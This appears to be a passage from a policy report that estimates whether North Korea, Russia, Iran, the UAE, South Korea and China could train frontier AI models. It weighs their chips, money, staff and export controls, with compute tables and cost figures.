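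Insiders could also steal from AI companies. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing while secretly working with firms in China. North Korea could use its IT workers to steal similar files, since they secretly work for a hostile government and AI companies hire remote contractors as other companies do.

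North Korea has robbed one of the largest crypto exchanges, even though exchanges guard billions of dollars and know that it targets them. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies would do better against the same attackers. A frontier model's weights may be harder to steal than cryptocurrency, though, because they are a very large file that a company can keep on a few closely watched machines, while a thief can move coins in minutes. North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but a successful theft might stay secret.

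North Korea has more reason than a ransomware gang to want such a model. It does not depend on victims agreeing to pay, and a single break-in brought it $6.3 billion, so a model that is slightly better at finding security flaws could be worth a great deal. Stolen weights would soon fall behind the frontier, but North Korea would only need the advantage long enough to carry out another theft.

### Where North Korea passes and fails

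North Korea could afford to train a model of Grok 4's size, but only since the Binance theft, and only if it can spend nearly all of what it kept and find someone to rent it chips. It could not afford to match the frontier of late 2026. It also falls far short on chips, and no amount of stolen cryptocurrency will change that while sanctions hold even roughly.

North Korea probably also fails the test on people, more because its people lack experience than because they lack talent. AI coding tools may help with this problem sooner than they help with chips. North Korea does best on the fourth test because it can protect a project at home for as long as it likes.

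North Korea could probably train a modest model, and unlike a criminal gang, it might want one that no foreigner had made or could tamper with. For general use, it would still do better with free Chinese models. Withholding weights therefore constrains North Korea, provided that the companies withholding them can keep its hackers out.

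## Russia: money and mathematicians without enough chips

On 26 November 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, published the weights of GigaChat 4, a language model with 708 billion parameters. Two Russian companies regularly train large language models, even though US export controls have kept Nvidia from selling advanced chips to Russia since 2022. Neither North Korea nor any sect, armed group or criminal gang is known to have trained one. Whether Russia could train a model that matches the frontier is an open question.

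### What Sber and Yandex have built

Sber is a state-controlled bank that also sells technology, and Yandex runs Russia's main search engine. Their recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. The computing needed to train such a model depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory it needs depends on the total.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Starting point |
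|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Alice AI LLM | October 2025 | 235 billion | undisclosed | foreign open weights |
| Sber, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion | from scratch |
| Sber, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion | Sber's own pre-training |
| Yandex, Alice AI Foundation | September 2026 | 80 billion | 3 billion | from scratch |
| Sber, GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion | Sber's own pre-training |

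Sber has trained its own models for years. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes an earlier generation that they trained from scratch. Sber acknowledges that GigaChat 3 Ultra uses the design of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, but it trained the model on its own collection of text. For the two later models, Sber has published checkpoints saved partway through pre-training, which a company that had only adapted someone else's model would not have.

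Yandex first built on existing open-source models. LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex* records that Yandex made Alice AI LLM by further training a model with open-source weights. Alice AI LLM has 235 billion parameters, the same number as one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which is probably the source. Yandex had already built YandexGPT 5 Pro from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In 2026 it switched to training from scratch, and Darth Sahara's (2026) *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* reports that the new 80-billion-parameter model beats the older one in 75% of comparisons.

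GigaChat 3.5 Ultra performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model seven months older. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports averages across 15 tests of 60.1 for GigaChat and 61.0 for DeepSeek. GigaChat was much weaker at command-line tasks, scoring 13.5 to DeepSeek's 29.2. DeepSeek V3.2 was some months behind the best closed models when it came out, which suggests that Sber was about a year behind the frontier in mid-2026.

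GigaChat 4 narrowed the gap on most tests. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026) reports that it tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks, at 87 points, and beat Qwen 3.5 in Russian conversation, 86 to 82. But *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 35.4% on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, compared with 74.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sber's comparison also left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, two of the strongest open-weight models.

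Outside tests are scarce and mostly Russian. Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, tested GigaChat on 500 computer science questions in early 2026. Its *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model answered 76.9% correctly and earned a 4, or "good", on Russia's five-point scale. GigaChat 3 Ultra came first on MERA, a Russian-language leaderboard. These results show competence in Russian and in textbook knowledge, but they don't measure how far GigaChat is from the frontier.

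Training compute is a better measure of that distance. Darth Sahara reports that Yandex used 17.5 trillion tokens in its main pre-training stage. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 3.2e23 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the modest 3e24 run and less than a thousandth of Grok 4's total. If Sber trained GigaChat 4 on the same number of tokens, it used about 4.3e24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. That would have taken about 1,900 H100-class chips 90 days. Sber may have used several times more, since reinforcement learning adds to the total, but that would still be far less than Grok 4 used.

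### Counting the chips

Nobody publishes a count of Russia's AI chips, so any estimate has to start from known machines. In November 2021 the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers included three from Yandex and two from Sber. Together they held about 4,600 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, and 1,200 older chips. Their combined peak speed equals that of around 1,600 H100s.

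Sanctions then ended legal sales, but middlemen kept supplying chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server holds eight H100s or comparable AMD chips, so this company alone supplied nearly 8,900 chips. The buyers paid about $270,000 a server, which is close to the ordinary price. Smuggling on this scale is evidently affordable, and it is limited by how many servers a front company can order before it attracts scrutiny.

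The two sources add up to about 10,500 H100-equivalents. The true figure is probably higher, because other shipments will have gone unreported and Russia also has some Chinese chips, so the table also includes a guess three times as large. The table shows how long a Grok 4-sized run of 468 million GPU-hours would take if every chip were used only for that run.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time for a 5e26 FLOP run |
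|---|---|---|
| Known machines, 2021 | 1,600 | 33 years |
| With the reported 2024 imports | 10,500 | 5 years |
| Three times that | 31,500 | 20 months |
| Needed for the longest sensible run | 75,000 | 8.6 months |
| Needed for a 90-day run | 217,000 | 90 days |

Even the generous estimate is less than half of what the slowest worthwhile run needs. The chips are also spread across many owners and buildings, and the owners are using them. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that Russian companies' use of cloud GPUs rose 507% in a year. They most often used Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card that is about as powerful as a good gaming card and is no use for large-scale training.

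Russia's Sber lists a lack of computing power among the main obstacles to AI in the country. Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, has said that sanctions limit Russia's computing power and widen its gap with the United States and China, according to AllMind.

### Money and state plans

Russia can afford a frontier run. Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024, or roughly $20 billion, which is twice the highest estimate for a Grok 4-sized project, including experiments. The state owns half of Sber and could direct it to spend the money. Matching Anthropic's recent spending of close to $40 billion a year would be harder for a government that is paying for a war and running a deficit.

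The official plans are much smaller than that. The government wants the country's supercomputers to reach one exaflop (1e18 operations a second) by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The national AI strategy gives a starting point of 0.073 exaflops in 2022, which matches the combined speed of Russia's machines on the TOP500 list, so the target evidently uses that list's 64-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops on the TOP500 test with 14,400 H100s. One exaflop is therefore about 26,000 H100s, around a third of what a Grok 4-sized run needs today.

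Sber is also investing in Russian chipmaking. In January it bought 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion roubles ($356 million), according to Tom's Hardware. The same money would buy about 7,000 H100s and a data centre to house them. Russian factories are many years from making an H100.

Power is plentiful by comparison. Russia generates around 1,200 terawatt-hours a year, and a cluster of 217,000 chips would use about 0.2% of that.

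### The people who left and the people who stayed

Russia's school team came second at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2020 and 2021, and Russian universities have trained excellent programmers for decades. Less of that talent went into AI research than one might expect. Fortune (2022) cites a Stanford University count of fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers from Russia in 2019, compared with more than 2,000 from the United States.

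Many specialists emigrated after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left that year and not come back. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing and employs many of the engineers who built Yandex's infrastructure. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, points out that Nebius signed a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft that no company based in Russia could have won.

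Kiselev, an economist, blames Russia's position more on its institutions than on sanctions. He quotes Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, who told a St Petersburg audience in 2016 that Russia wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning technology without property rights, independent courts or political competition. The argument explains well why founders leave, but less well why Russia has no frontier model, because China also lacks independent courts and political competition, yet its companies are only months behind.

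GigaChat 4 is evidence that enough skilled people stayed in Russia. Training a model of that size without the run collapsing is hard, and Sber has now done it several times with a design partly its own. Its engineers have not worked on a cluster of 75,000 chips, but they would start far ahead of any in North Korea. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* reports that Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra Group thinks the chip shortage could help by forcing Russian developers to write efficient algorithms. But Chinese developers also face a shortage, and they have more chips than Russian developers do.

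### Running Chinese models instead

CSIS says Russia has chosen not to compete at the frontier. It says Russian developers build on open-weight models, chiefly Llama from Meta, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and adapt them for government departments and the military. Sber and Yandex are exceptions, but most other Russian developers fit this description. For example, T-Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, based its T-Pro models on Qwen.

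Adapting a strong foreign model makes more sense for Russian actors than training one, because fine-tuning costs thousands of dollars and starts from a better model than any Russian company can train. Of the models available in November 2026, DeepSeek's free model scored twice as high as GigaChat 4 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Sber itself used a method that DeepSeek published in 16 of GigaChat 4's 64 attention layers.

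Training models in Russia still has advantages. Vedyakhin wants at least two or three original Russian models for sensitive public services. A foreign model could contain a hidden weakness, or biases that fine-tuning does not remove, and Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Russian models also perform better on Russian subjects. Yandex's does particularly well on Russian law, literature and history, and foreign developers have little reason to catch up.

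None of these advantages matters much for doing harm. A military planner or hacker who wants the most capable model will care little about its knowledge of Russian literature, and can download a Chinese model. RAND places Russian intelligence services among the few in its highest category of attackers, so they might also steal a closed model.

Russia has enough chips to run whatever models it obtains. Faisal reports that the compact version of GigaChat 4 runs on 16 H100s, so a stock of 10,500 could run more than 600 copies of a model that size at once.

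### Chinese chips and rented computing

Sber wants to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The first one available, the 950PR, is best at running finished models. The training version, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Huawei rates the 950 series at about half an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so replacing 75,000 H100s would take around 150,000 Ascend chips and engineers able to make them work together. Huawei's customers in China already want more chips than it can make, so Russia would be asking China to put Russian models ahead of its own.

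Renting chips abroad would avoid the need to smuggle them, and Russia has the money. But Sber is under US blocking sanctions, and a cloud company that knowingly served it would risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips. A front company could probably hide a modest training run from its provider, as a criminal gang's might, but not one on 75,000 chips.

Either route could work only if a foreign government helped, and China is the only likely candidate with enough chips. Nothing so far suggests that China would do more than sell Russia modest quantities of them.

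### Iran

Iran has the same problem and far fewer resources. In March 2025 its government unveiled a prototype national AI platform, developed largely at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which officials said would keep working if Iran were cut off from the global internet. Iran's best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, started in 2021 at 0.56 petaflops, about what 14 H100s achieve on the same test. Traders have probably smuggled in some advanced chips despite US sanctions, but there is no known shipment like the Indian one.

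Iran also has no equivalent of Sber or Yandex. Sanctions helped Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s, but Kiselev writes that members of the elite then seized the successful firms, and many entrepreneurs gave up. The country's published language models are mostly small adaptations. Dorna is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the company Part fine-tuned in Persian.

Iranian state hackers use foreign models heavily. Google reported in January 2025 that they used Gemini more than any other government's hackers did. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about the kind of industrial control equipment that runs water systems.

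### The verdict on the four tests

Russia has enough money to train a model of Grok 4's size, though it could not afford to spend like Anthropic year after year. It probably has enough skilled people, despite emigration, if Sber and Yandex pooled their best engineers. It also has enough time, though a 110-megawatt data centre would be safer in Siberia than near Moscow. Ukrainian drones have hit Russian energy sites often enough that, as Kiselev notes, companies now pay for their own air defences.

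Russia has too few chips to train a frontier model. Even the slowest possible run would need two to seven times as many as it has, and the gap widens each year as the frontier advances. Iran falls much further short on chips, and also lacks the people and probably the money. For a modest model with one dangerous skill, Russia passes all four tests, and Sber has very likely already done a run that size. Withholding weights therefore denies Russia little beyond the newest capabilities, and those only until someone publishes equivalent ones or Russian spies steal them.

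## The United Arab Emirates: a small state that can buy a training run

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has roughly ten million residents, about nine in ten of them foreign, and some of the world's largest state investment funds. One of them, Mubadala in Abu Dhabi, managed about $330 billion at the end of 2024. The computing for a model of Grok 4's size, including experiments, would cost between 1% and 3% of that. Unlike Russia, the UAE can legally buy advanced American chips, with US government approval. American officials have worried less about what the UAE might do with a frontier model than about Chinese companies getting the chips or access to them.

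### Falcon, Jais and K2

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, published Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. Each was briefly among the strongest models anyone could download. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. That comes to 3.8e24 FLOP, slightly more than the modest run of 3e24 and nearly a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Renting chips for the final run would cost about $7 million today. Falcon 180B performed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it was six to ten months behind the frontier.

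TII then turned to smaller models. The largest model in its Falcon 3 family (December 2024) has 10 billion parameters, and the largest in its Falcon-H1 family (May 2025) has 34 billion.

The country's other main developer is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which works closely with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. In August 2023 the two released Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, together with the American chipmaker Cerebras. K2 Think, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, followed in September 2025. Its developers said it matched much larger models at reasoning, but researchers at ETH Zurich found that one of the tests overlapped with its training data.

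MBZUAI trained its next model, K2-V2, from scratch and published it in December 2025. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 5e24 FLOP. The training compute of the largest Emirati runs with public details therefore grew by about a third in just over two years, while frontier training compute grew more than twentyfold between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

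K2-V2's developers reported that it came close to a Qwen model from April 2025 that was itself some months behind the best closed models. That suggests a lag of about a year. More recent independent evidence is indirect. In August 2026 South Korea's science ministry said that Motif 3, a Korean model, was the best from any country outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif 3 scored 47 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis and ranked tenth in the world. If the ministry is right, every Emirati model scored lower.

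### A hired team

Most of the people who built these models came from abroad. The paper describing the Falcon family has only 14 authors, several of them from LightOn, a Paris start-up that worked with TII. Three of them soon left to found their own company, Adaptive ML. MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and its model-building institute has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris, where many of the researchers it wants already live.

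The UAE can afford to hire the engineers. A hundred of them at $330,000 each would cost $33 million a year, and in 2024 TII committed $300 million to a foundation supporting the Falcon models. Keeping them is harder, because researchers who want to work on the largest training runs can do so at a handful of American and Chinese companies but not yet in Abu Dhabi.

Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which already have such teams. But a minority shareholder does not get a copy of the weights.

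### Chips on licence

Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE. Falcon 180B had come out a month earlier, and Emirati training runs have hardly grown since. The controls may be part of the reason, but TII also chose to make models that run on cheap hardware, and it could have rented more chips in the United States.

G42 has spent three years trying to satisfy the US government. Fortune (2023) reported that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised to stop buying servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company blacklisted by the United States. G42 had removed the Huawei equipment by the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch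 its data centres*.

The chips still came slowly. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on a framework for cooperation. According to Fortune (2025), a draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about as many as Anthropic or Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025. But in October the Commerce Department approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that G42's licences were still unresolved, even though the company was advertising "gold-standard" protection against diversion to China.

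The first large approval came in November 2025, six months after the framework. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that G42 could receive computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip, if it met strict security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the licence covered the equivalent of about 87,500 H100s. G42 could train a model of Grok 4's size with that computing power in a little over seven months if it used the chips for nothing else.

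In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the terms:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of those agencies, cannot.
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42, can also receive them, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it they must become American companies by then or apply again.
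- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, have the same access with no expiry date.
- Everyone else in the country still needs a licence.

Neither TII nor MBZUAI appears on the list by name. TII might count as a government agency, but MBZUAI, a university that depends on state grants, may well be an excluded grantee. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrects press reports that described the rule as ending licensing for the whole country.

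The April deadline gives Washington great influence over G42. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Although the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, its leading AI company may have to give up majority Emirati ownership to keep buying chips.

Critics in the United States think the terms are too generous. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. It also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objects that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly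 bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

A later government could reverse the rule as easily as this one wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a regulation of 19 November 2026 that imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and two other countries. The regulation also requires a licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power, a condition that would probably apply to G42. Some members of Congress want tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) reports that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has helped their cause. The experts Hancock interviewed expect Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts.

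### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE is also building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to reach five gigawatts, which Hancock says would make it the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. One gigawatt would power about 670,000 H100s, three times as many as a 90-day training run of Grok 4's size needs. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the cluster's actual computing capacity should be higher.

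The UAE will control very little of this computing power. G42 will own the buildings, but American customers will use and sell the computing power, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. The UAE could physically seize the machines for a project of its own, but it would then lose the supply of new chips, the spare parts and the engineers who keep the cluster running. The cluster would be out of date within a couple of years.

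The UAE has enough electricity for a training run. A cluster drawing 325 megawatts would use less than 2% of what the country generates. The physical safety of its data centres is less certain than it looked in 2025, because Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres there in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has about five times the UAE's population, its own chip industry, and large companies with experienced software engineers. Its government has been unusually open about what it takes to build a national model and how hard it is to keep up.

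Korea's science ministry began a competition in June 2025 to produce models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. It chose five teams and gave them chips. In January 2026 it eliminated two, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then changed its own rules to let in the start-up Motif, which it eliminated in August.

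Motif objected to its elimination because its model scored best on the outside measure. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores.

| Team | Model | Artificial Analysis index | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | advanced |

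Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and the index for only 25 of those 40. By Motif's calculation, the scoring formula reduced its 16-point lead over LG to about four. Experts and ordinary users awarded the other 60 points, and the ministry said Motif did worse on usability. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had trained its model to the test, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

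Each surviving team gets a small amount of computing, about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. The ministry values that at 40 billion won per team, or about $30 million, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). A B200 is roughly as fast as a GB300 in training, so 1,000 of them equal about 2,500 H100s. Running nonstop for six months, they would produce about 1.2e25 FLOP, a fortieth of Grok 4's total, with nothing set aside for experiments. The teams add their own chips, and their models are ambitious. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version.

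By the autumn the ministry had accepted that this was too little. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials think the 95% target has become harder to reach since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. The contest will continue, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. The government will also put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate frontier project that starts in March 2027, with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the money, which could bring the total to about $7 billion, the middle of the estimated cost range for a project of Grok 4's size.

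Even so, the stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which are months behind the frontier. Choi Kyoung-jin, a researcher at Gachon University, told Lee that the government should say what it wants to achieve, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Grok 4 will be about 20 months old when the Korean project begins.

### Mistral and Humain

France got its national developer, Mistral AI, without a contest. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023, and private investors have provided most of its funding. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter open-weight model published in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. In 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 GB300s. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has started by acquiring chips. Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's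 sovereign wealth fund, received approval for 35,000 chips on the same day that G42 did, and has said it plans to buy 600,000. Semafor reports that it wants 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Its Arabic model, ALLaM, has only 34 billion parameters. xAI is an early customer for its data centres.

### Why most states adapt open models

Few governments have tried to match frontier models. Most fine-tune an open-weight model on their own language, laws and records. *Open Source* (2026), a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, makes the case for this approach for middle powers, meaning states with strong technology sectors that still can't compete with the largest American and Chinese companies.

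The institute argues that spending money on a national model built from scratch achieves very little because the model soon becomes obsolete. Most of the economic benefit of AI comes from using it in hospitals, offices and factories, and a government can do that with somebody else's model. Many of these jobs suit small, specialised models that are cheap to adapt. The government also controls court records, health data and public contracts, which the model's developer doesn't have. Ukraine, for example, built its national model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. In the paper's foreword, Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

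Emirati developers have often built on models that others trained. K2 Think is based on Qwen, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Jais, released in 2024, is based on Meta's Llama 2.

I find the economic argument convincing. Fine-tuning costs thousands of dollars, while Korea's surviving teams each received about $30 million of computing for half a year and still scored well below the best downloadable models. But the argument only holds while someone keeps publishing strong weights. The institute accepts that a country adopting open models still depends on foreign chips and cloud companies, and warns that suppliers may use a free model to sell related products and services. It thinks openness will be worth having even if the gap between open and closed models widens, and that seems right for a tax office, which doesn't need the best model.

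The case for adapting open models is weaker for national security. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, justifies the frontier project partly by the need to respond to cyber threats, and a country defending its networks needs a model that isn't several months behind the attacker's. Criminal gangs can also download any open model that a state adapts. Whether a middle power should train its own model therefore depends mostly on what it wants the model for. Training one also teaches a country's engineers skills that fine-tuning does not, and the Korean ministry hopes the contest will supply people for the frontier project.

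### Rich states and their chip supplier

Mid-sized states differ too much in money, programmers and access to chips for the category to settle who could train a frontier model. Ukraine has good programmers but no money to spare, while the Gulf states have money but hire their programmers from abroad. South Korea has both, and it has some influence over Nvidia, its chip supplier, because Nvidia needs memory chips made in South Korean factories. Russia has money and engineers but cannot legally buy the chips it would need.

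The table converts each programme's chips to H100 equivalents and shows how long those chips would take to train a model of Grok 4's size if they did nothing else. The longest run worth doing is about 8.6 months. The Korean figure for 2027 assumes that a Vera Rubin chip does the work of eight H100s, which is plausible but uncertain.

| Programme | Chips | In H100s | Time for a 5e26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
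| UAE, G42's 2025 licence | 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 | 7 months |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's 2025 licence | 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 | 7 months |
| South Korea, frontier project from 2027 | 10,000 Vera Rubins | 80,000 | 8 months |
| France, Mistral's new data centre | 13,800 GB300s | 34,500 | 19 months |
| South Korea, one team in the contest | 1,000 B200s | 2,500 | 21 years |

All of these chips are Nvidia's, and the US government decides who may have them. So the mid-sized states that can pay for a frontier run are mostly American allies or partners, and they have a strong reason not to use the chips in ways that would anger Washington. This incentive makes them less worrying as threat actors than their budgets alone would make them, but it is weaker protection against one of them publishing a model.

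### What the UAE could do today

The UAE can afford to train a frontier model more easily than any other actor considered so far. It could pay for a model of Grok 4's size from one wealth fund with little strain, though matching Anthropic's spending of almost $40 billion a year would be a serious commitment even for Abu Dhabi.

The UAE also has enough chips for now. G42's first large licence alone covers enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and the July rule does not forbid G42 from training its own model. But the run would take seven months, and G42's approval expires in April 2027. A frontier project needs new chips every year, so the American government could end such a project by letting an approval lapse.

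Finding experienced staff is the most doubtful requirement. The UAE has teams that have trained models from scratch, but none is publicly known to have trained one at even a fiftieth of Grok 4's scale. It would have to hire perhaps a few dozen engineers who have worked at the larger scale, and most of them work for the companies it would be trying to match. Having enough time to finish the training run is a smaller problem, since no police force would interfere and Iran is the only neighbour likely to attack the site.

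The UAE could probably train a near-frontier model within a year or two if it made that a national priority and the United States did not object. It already has what it needs to train a modest model with one dangerous skill, since its Technology Innovation Institute (TII) did a training run of that size in 2023 on rented machines.

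## China: Moonshot and DeepSeek under export controls

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company of about 300 people, launched Kimi K3, which ranked just behind the best OpenAI and Anthropic models in Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot published the weights later that month. Nobody has shown that Moonshot had the weights of any American frontier model, and American law barred it from buying the newest chips. K3 is therefore the best evidence for the claim that withholding weights is futile, but the strength of that evidence depends on how Moonshot built the model, which people dispute.

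### The chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the machinery for making them. The first limits depended partly on how quickly a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data less than half as fast.

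A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by introducing total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need an export licence. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The H800 has the same TPP, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence.

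The controls have since loosened in some places and tightened in others. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that set worldwide licensing requirements for AI chips. According to Quartz (2026), this raised the question of whether Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that such subsidiaries had needed a licence since November 2023.

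BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China the H200, a chip as fast as the H100 with more memory. Since January, officials have reviewed those sales case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also legally rent chips that it could not buy, as long as they stayed outside China. The new rule ends this for large customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

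It is uncertain how strictly officials will enforce the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), concluded that Commerce, which will now have to enforce the rule, had resisted it to the end.

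### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published V3 in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3e24 FLOP, the size of the modest run priced in earlier sections.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

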